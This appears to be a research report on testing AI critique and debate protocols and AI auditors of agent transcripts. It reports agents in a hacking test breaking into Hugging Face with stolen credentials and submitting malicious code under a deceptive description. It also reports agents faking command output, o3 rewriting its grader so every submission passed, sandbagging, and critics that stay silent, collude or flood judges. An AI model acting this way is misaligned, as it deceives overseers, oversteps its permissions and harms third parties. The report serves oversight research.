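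Guan and Hou conclude that the problem is a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models learn in training, rather than scale. But the limitations they list include small models, shallow debates and noisy verdicts from the models that stood in for people. The main training run lasted at most 100 iterations and updated the prover every fifth iteration, so the prover had at most about 20 updates.

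The researchers also did not measure obfuscation, so the experiment can't show whether the protocol prevents it. It does show that the theory's assumptions are hard to meet in practice. The prover must be able to break claims into relevant parts, and the estimator must be able to give sensible probabilities, before either can learn much from the rewards. Training each skill separately first, as the researchers suggest, would make a later failure easier to interpret.

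### Silence, collusion and floods of objections

A critic might also learn to stay silent about flaws. In training on tasks with known answers, Xi and colleagues' critics left errors uncorrected under two of their rewards, which is some evidence for this. A critic might also agree with a flawed answer because it predicts that an objection wouldn't convince the judge. The arithmetic of the mixed reward rule creates this incentive, but it is still a conjecture that models would learn to act on it. Arcadia's study couldn't test this because its critics had to attack every answer.

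The critic and the answerer could collude. For example, the critic might ignore a flaw in return for similar treatment when the roles were reversed. Zero-sum rewards make this unattractive for the same reason as the mixed rule, since the two models can't increase their combined reward.

They could still collude if they shared a goal outside the game, such as getting a particular wrong answer accepted, and two copies of one model might easily share such a goal. This is a conjecture, because none of the experiments in this section tested for it. Arnesen and colleagues' training method offers some protection, because it compares two speeches for the same side. If the model sometimes tries to win, those speeches will score better than the ones where it deliberately loses, and training will discourage losing on purpose.

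A critic could also flood the judge with minor points. Suppose a judge rejects an answer if it accepts any objection, and has an independent 5% chance of accepting each false one. It would then reject a correct answer 14% of the time after three false objections (1 − 0.95³) and 46% of the time after twelve (1 − 0.95¹²).

Parts of this problem have already appeared in experiments. McAleese and colleagues found more invented bugs and nitpicks in longer critiques. In Arcadia's study, flooding the judge with objections could also backfire, because false objections made the judge distrust the real one that followed. None of these experiments showed a critic learning to flood a judge because it was rewarded for doing so, but the trained consultants became more repetitive, which suggests that models can pick up low-effort habits that please a particular judge.

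Developers could limit the number of objections, as Arcadia did by asking for the strongest one to three flaws. That encourages the critic to choose carefully, but a judge that needs a full list of defects before accepting a program would have to ask again after each repair.

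## How a critique protocol is tested before it is relied on

Before relying on a critique protocol, developers should measure four things separately:

- the critic's verdicts, meaning how well they separate correct answers from flawed ones;
- the stated flaws, meaning whether each one exists and justifies the verdict;
- the effect on the judge, meaning how much more accurate the judge is with the criticism than without it;
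- the effect on the trained model, meaning whether its answers become more correct by a standard the judge never sees.

A good score on one measure can hide a bad score on another. For example, human approval can rise while answers become no more correct. A measure can also miss an improvement, as when verdict accuracy didn't show that DeepSeek's proof checker was giving better reasons. A critic adds little if the judge is just as accurate, so it is worth comparing their accuracy before running a full test.

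The later measurements cost more. The first needs only answers with known labels, while the fourth needs a training run or at least best-of-n.

### Right verdicts and wrong reasons

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) measured models' verdicts separately from their reasons. It used five datasets of long solutions, some correct and some flawed, in which experts had identified the errors. Models had to say whether each solution was correct and, if not, what was wrong with it.

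The table gives the best model's score on six of the tests, with human scores where they exist. The verdict score is F1, and the other score is the share of flawed items in which the model or person found the same error as the experts.

| Material | Items | Verdict, best model | Error named, best model | Verdict, people | Error named, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 222 | 0.937 | 80.4% | 0.548 | 34.4% |
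| Graduate-level science | 382 | 0.799 | 69.1% | – | – |
| Questions on theorems | 190 | 0.872 | 87.4% | – | – |
| Arguments about programs | 929 | 0.970 | 76.8% | 0.890 | 59.6% |
| Arguments with the right verdict but a wrong reason | 294 | – | 40.1% | – | 26.4% |
| Surgery, sentence by sentence | 1,813 | 0.936 | 81.9% | 0.940 | 84.6% |

The fifth row matters most for critique protocols. Each item is an argument that correctly accepts or rejects a program but gets the reason wrong, and the best model found the mistake only 40% of the time. Developers rely on this skill when they ask one model to check another's reasons. People did even worse, which suggests that some items have no clear answer. The newest models tested were o3 and Claude Opus 4, from 2025, so current models would probably score higher.

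The verdict scores are hard to compare across rows because the share of correct items varies. A critic that called everything correct would score 0.44 on the medical questions, 0.67 on science and 0.81 on surgery. The gap between verdicts and reasons is clearer on the science questions, where GPT-4o's verdicts were about as good as those of Claude Opus 4, but it was worse at naming the error.

Other benchmarks differ in how precisely the critic must locate the flaw. According to *RPCBench* (2026), ReaLMistake tests whether models notice realistic errors in model-written responses, and ProcessBench asks for the earliest wrong step in a mathematical solution. *MMPCBench* (2026) gives a diagnosis 2 points for the root cause of a flaw, 1 for something related and 0 for something irrelevant, then scores the proposed remedy separately. It averages the diagnosis score only over the flaws the model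 noticed. A model that notices ten easy flaws out of 100 and explains them perfectly would therefore get a higher diagnosis score than one that notices 90 and explains most of them well. Other models grade the answers, and they agreed with human graders on 78% of a sample of 180.

### Where the test flaws come from

Inserted errors are convenient because testers know where they are. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), models inserted errors into scientific papers for AI reviewers to find. In a manually audited sample, 82.5% of the insertions were actual errors, so a perfect reviewer would score about 82.5%. The benchmark measures missed errors but not false alarms, because when a reviewer criticised an unaltered passage, the researchers could not tell whether the flaw was real. The models that insert errors may also favour kinds that other models notice easily. Training on artificial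 errors has a similar risk. In *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026), researchers suspected that a critic trained on synthetic errors had learned the quirks of that data instead of how to find real errors.

Errors that models make on their own are closer to what a critic will meet in use, but experts have to label them. If the experts overlook a flaw, a critic that finds it is penalized for a false alarm. Clear items can also be hard to collect. The experts for *FindTheFlaws* marked 222 of 319 medical items and 120 of 192 Lojban items as reliable.

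A program can label thousands of answers cheaply by running tests or comparing final results. If the tests are thorough, the labels show whether an answer is correct, but not why it is wrong. For one set of 633 programs, Recchia and colleagues had no record of what the bugs were, so they could score only the models' verdicts. Automatic checks also don't work for most essays and research plans, where a judge needs a critic more.

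Recchia and colleagues warn that the errors in their datasets may differ from those made by a deceptive model or by one trained to win debates. Most test sets have this limitation, even when their labels are good.

### How much a flaw matters

A critic can report a real flaw that hardly affects the answer, such as a missing comment in a working program. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) measures importance directly. It contains 951 critiques of 442 short texts on subjects such as ethics, AI safety and politics, which usually have no answer key. Six people produced 1,458 sets of ratings.

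The two most important ratings are centrality and strength, each scored from 0 to 1. Centrality is how much of the text's position would fail if the claims the critique attacks were false. Strength is how far the critique refutes those claims. Their product is how far the critique refutes the whole position, so a product of 0.25 means that someone who had been convinced of the position should lower their confidence by a quarter.

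One of the texts praises approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, partly because it lets them vote honestly without thinking about strategy. The critique describes a voter who likes both A and B, slightly prefers A, and hates C. If C has no chance and B might beat A, the voter does best to approve only A, which means voting strategically. Four people rated this critique.

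| Rater | Centrality | Strength | Product | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Finnveden | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Nguyen | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Oesterheld | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

Cooper and Finnveden disagree by 0.27 about the strength but only by about 0.02 about the product. Raters often can't tell whether a critique strongly refutes a minor claim or slightly weakens a major one, and multiplying makes that choice matter less. All four rated the critique's correctness at 0.96 or higher, meaning that nearly everything in it is true, but it refutes only a fifth to a third of the position.

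The dataset also tests how well models judge critiques. If a critique is reasonably clear, the model's loss is

The weighted sum of the errors is 0.5 × (error in the overall rating) + 0.2 × (error in the product) + 0.1 × (errors in correctness and clarity) + 0.05 × (errors in two smaller ratings).

One text claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all her beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". That objection fails, because the premise only reports what somebody believes, and the moral claim enters with the second premise. Cooper gave the critique 0 for strength, correctness and overall quality. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9, 1 and 0.9, and agreed with Cooper on everything else. Its loss was

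0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73.

The best model, GPT-5, had an average loss of 0.211, and Opus 4 averaged 0.242. Both models are from 2025. On the 209 critiques that Oesterheld and Cooper both rated, Oesterheld's loss against Cooper's ratings was 0.139, compared with 0.208 for GPT-5. Cooper and colleagues caution that a model could score well by recognising style, because the model-written critiques are disproportionately weak and the researchers' long ones are almost always strong.

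Ratings like these still depend on people's judgment, but discussion resolved most of the differences. After seven or eight hours of meetings, the raters had only three large disagreements left on a test set of 52 critiques. They largely agreed about one critique's strength but disagreed about whether its conclusion was true.

### When real flaws are rare

Test sets tend to contain many more flaws than ordinary work. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* tests critics on 3,600 passages, half of which contain an error. Suppose instead that a critic reviews 1,000 answers, 5% of which are flawed. If it catches 80% of the flawed answers and raises a false alarm on 10% of the correct ones, it will flag 40 flawed answers and 95 correct ones.

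| | Critic reports a flaw | Critic reports nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Correct answers | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 reports, about 30%, are true. If half the answers had been flawed, the same critic would have made 400 true reports and 50 false ones, so 89% would have been true. The share of true reports falls as the answerer improves. If only 1% of answers were flawed, there would be 8 true reports and 99 false ones.

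The critic is still useful, because a person who reads 135 answers instead of 1,000 can find 40 of the 50 flaws. But the person has to check each report, because accepting them all would mean rejecting 95 good answers to catch 40 bad ones. Somebody also has to sample the 865 answers that passed, because ten of them are flawed. A random sample of 100 would miss all ten about 29% of the time.

*Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026) reports false-alarm problems of this size in practice. A model labelled texts with themes, and for four themes between 20% and 53% of its positive labels were wrong. A second model then critiqued those labels. For the worst theme, mentor engagement, it caught 84% of the wrong labels, and 79% of its rejections were justified. Applied to 100 positive labels, this critique would reduce the share of wrong ones from 53% to about 20% but also discard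 about 12 of the 47 correct ones. For policy compliance, the second model made no unjustified rejections but caught only 58% of the wrong labels, which would reduce their share from 20% to about 10%.

### Tests for manipulation

The tests so far assume that nobody is trying to beat them. A trained answerer or critic may learn to beat them, so developers also need other tests.

In an on-policy test, the current answerer writes new answers and the critic reviews them in the setting where developers plan to use it. Unlike a fixed test set, this test doesn't make self-review look better than it is. The result applies only to that version of the models, so developers have to label new answers and repeat the test after each round of training. An on-policy test can also easily miss rare behaviour.

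Testers can also give the judge answers they know to be wrong, with and without a persuasive defence, and measure how much more often it accepts the defended ones. *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes a similar experiment with borderline cases, to test whether an AI system can make its auditor less independent by explaining its point of view. Known-bad cases can also test a whole audit. At Anthropic, a person working with an automated auditing agent identified three models that were overtly trying to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. This is encouraging, but five models is a small sample. An audit that caught only 37% of saboteurs would still catch all three about 5% of the time. The result also doesn't show whether the audit would catch a model that hides its sabotage well.

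In another test, researchers instruct the critic to mislead the judge by attacking correct answers and approving flawed ones. If the judge's accuracy falls sharply, the protocol is unsafe with a dishonest critic. If it doesn't, the critic may just have been bad at lying, as older models were when researchers asked them to defend wrong answers to easy coding questions. The test also doesn't show whether a critic would mislead the judge without being told to. The claim-and-negation test is a useful addition because the critic isn't told to deceive anyone in it.

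The last test repeats the others while selecting harder for answers the judge approves of. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that always fools the judge. A test on 300 ordinary answers has a 74% chance of missing the trick, but if the judge picks its favourite from 1,000 answers, there is a 63% chance that the pick contains it. Developers can therefore check for judge exploitation by gradually raising *n*, the number of answers the judge picks from, and comparing the judge's approval with the true accuracy at each step. A good result rules out only tricks that the answerer already produces at least about once in *n* answers.

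### METR and the Hugging Face transcripts

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows what happens when people have to rely on AI reviewers for more work than they can check. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two people to OpenAI, along with a contractor from Redwood Research. They had six days there to study about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, which Semafor equated to about 10,000 novels.

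The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts. In each of twelve sweeps, it looked for a particular kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans, and rated each example from 1 to 5 for importance. Other agents then read the highest-rated examples and some random ones, followed them up in the transcripts and wrote reports. The reports ran to well over 1,000 pages, and the investigators spot-checked as much as they could. METR calls the agents "often-unreliable" and says it had to defer to them to a substantial extent.

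The known mistakes include most of the ones a critic can make:

- **Missed data.** One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time.
- **Invented findings.** Another agent reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.
- **Missed behaviour.** An early sweep for deception did not pick up cases in which agents had faked the output of their own commands. A sweep designed to find tampering led to at least 96 successful cases.
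- **Sympathy with the author.** An agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description. The reviewer did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive.

A critique of a critique can also make matters worse. In the last case, a second reviewer suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents on the attackers' message board had approved the submission.

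The checks that worked best had answers the investigators could verify. To find out whether they had all the relevant transcripts, they picked 100 random messages from the board and had an agent search for the action that wrote each one. It found the action for 93, and for six more it found the agent that was probably or certainly responsible. This is good evidence that few transcripts were missing, but it doesn't test whether the reviewers interpreted them correctly. The search could also miss things. In an earlier, smaller set of transcripts, it had found the writers of three of 15 messages about the attack, while a more detailed search by OpenAI found six.

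The investigators also had to estimate when each action took place. To test their method, they hid about 139,000 known times and predicted them from the surrounding ones. The median error was 12 seconds and the worst was about nine hours, but known times tend to cluster, so this mostly tested the easy cases. They therefore asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions, and their estimates matched to within a few minutes.

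None of these checks could rule out deliberate deception. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but is not confident it would have caught them. METR thinks a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, although no one could have read everything by hand in the time available.

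### How reliable AI auditors are

METR's experience led Hall and Thompson to measure such auditors against human labels in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026). They used MALT, a collection of METR transcripts in which people had marked misbehaviour, and kept the auditing prompt close to METR's original. The five auditors were GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two other Claude models refused the task.

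At a 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking (cheating to get a better score) and about 80% of the sandbagging. All five auditors caught a case in which o3 had rewritten its grading function so that every submission passed. The sandbagging result may not hold for real cases, because researchers typically produced the examples by telling a model to sabotage its task and then removing the instruction from its reasoning.

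Catching more misbehaviour also meant more false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that these auditors are not yet suitable where people need to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The reason is that an estimate can allow for known error rates. If auditors flag a share *f* of transcripts, catch 80% of the bad ones and wrongly flag 5% of the good ones, the true share of bad transcripts is

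(*f* − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05).

If the auditors flag 5.75% of the transcripts, the estimated rate of misbehaviour is 1%. This estimate is unreliable when misbehaviour is rare, because a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can change it substantially. If the real false-alarm rate were 6% instead of the assumed 5%, the auditors would flag 6.74% of the transcripts and the estimate would be 2.3%, more than twice the true rate. Anyone using an auditor this way has to measure its false-alarm rate on the same kind of transcripts, which again requires human labels.

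Writing a whole report is harder than labelling a transcript. The post *how good are slop vestigators* tests whether models can reproduce a human investigation of a swarm of OpenAI agents that had left messages on a German wiki. Twelve models received the logs and had up to two hours to write a report. Coverage of the human report's findings made up 70% of the score, and the quality of the summary made up the other 30%. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average of 51.5%. GPT-6 Astra averaged 38.4%, partly because it was bad at choosing which findings to include.

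Another model graded the reports. Its scores were within 0.1 of the researchers' in 26 of 30 cases, but the researchers had seen its scores before deciding on theirs, so the true agreement may be lower.

OpenAI's models were less likely than others to suggest that the swarm came from an AI company. To test whether the models were protecting OpenAI, the researchers replaced its name in the logs with Anthropic's. They found no statistically significant sign of loyalty to either company, but a reader pointed out that the models might still have recognised their own writing style.

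Another reader objected that the benchmark provides all the logs at the start, whereas METR's investigators had to work out what was missing. The transcripts they first received covered only about 30% of the agents' activity in the attack, so even a perfect reviewer of those transcripts would have missed most of the activity.
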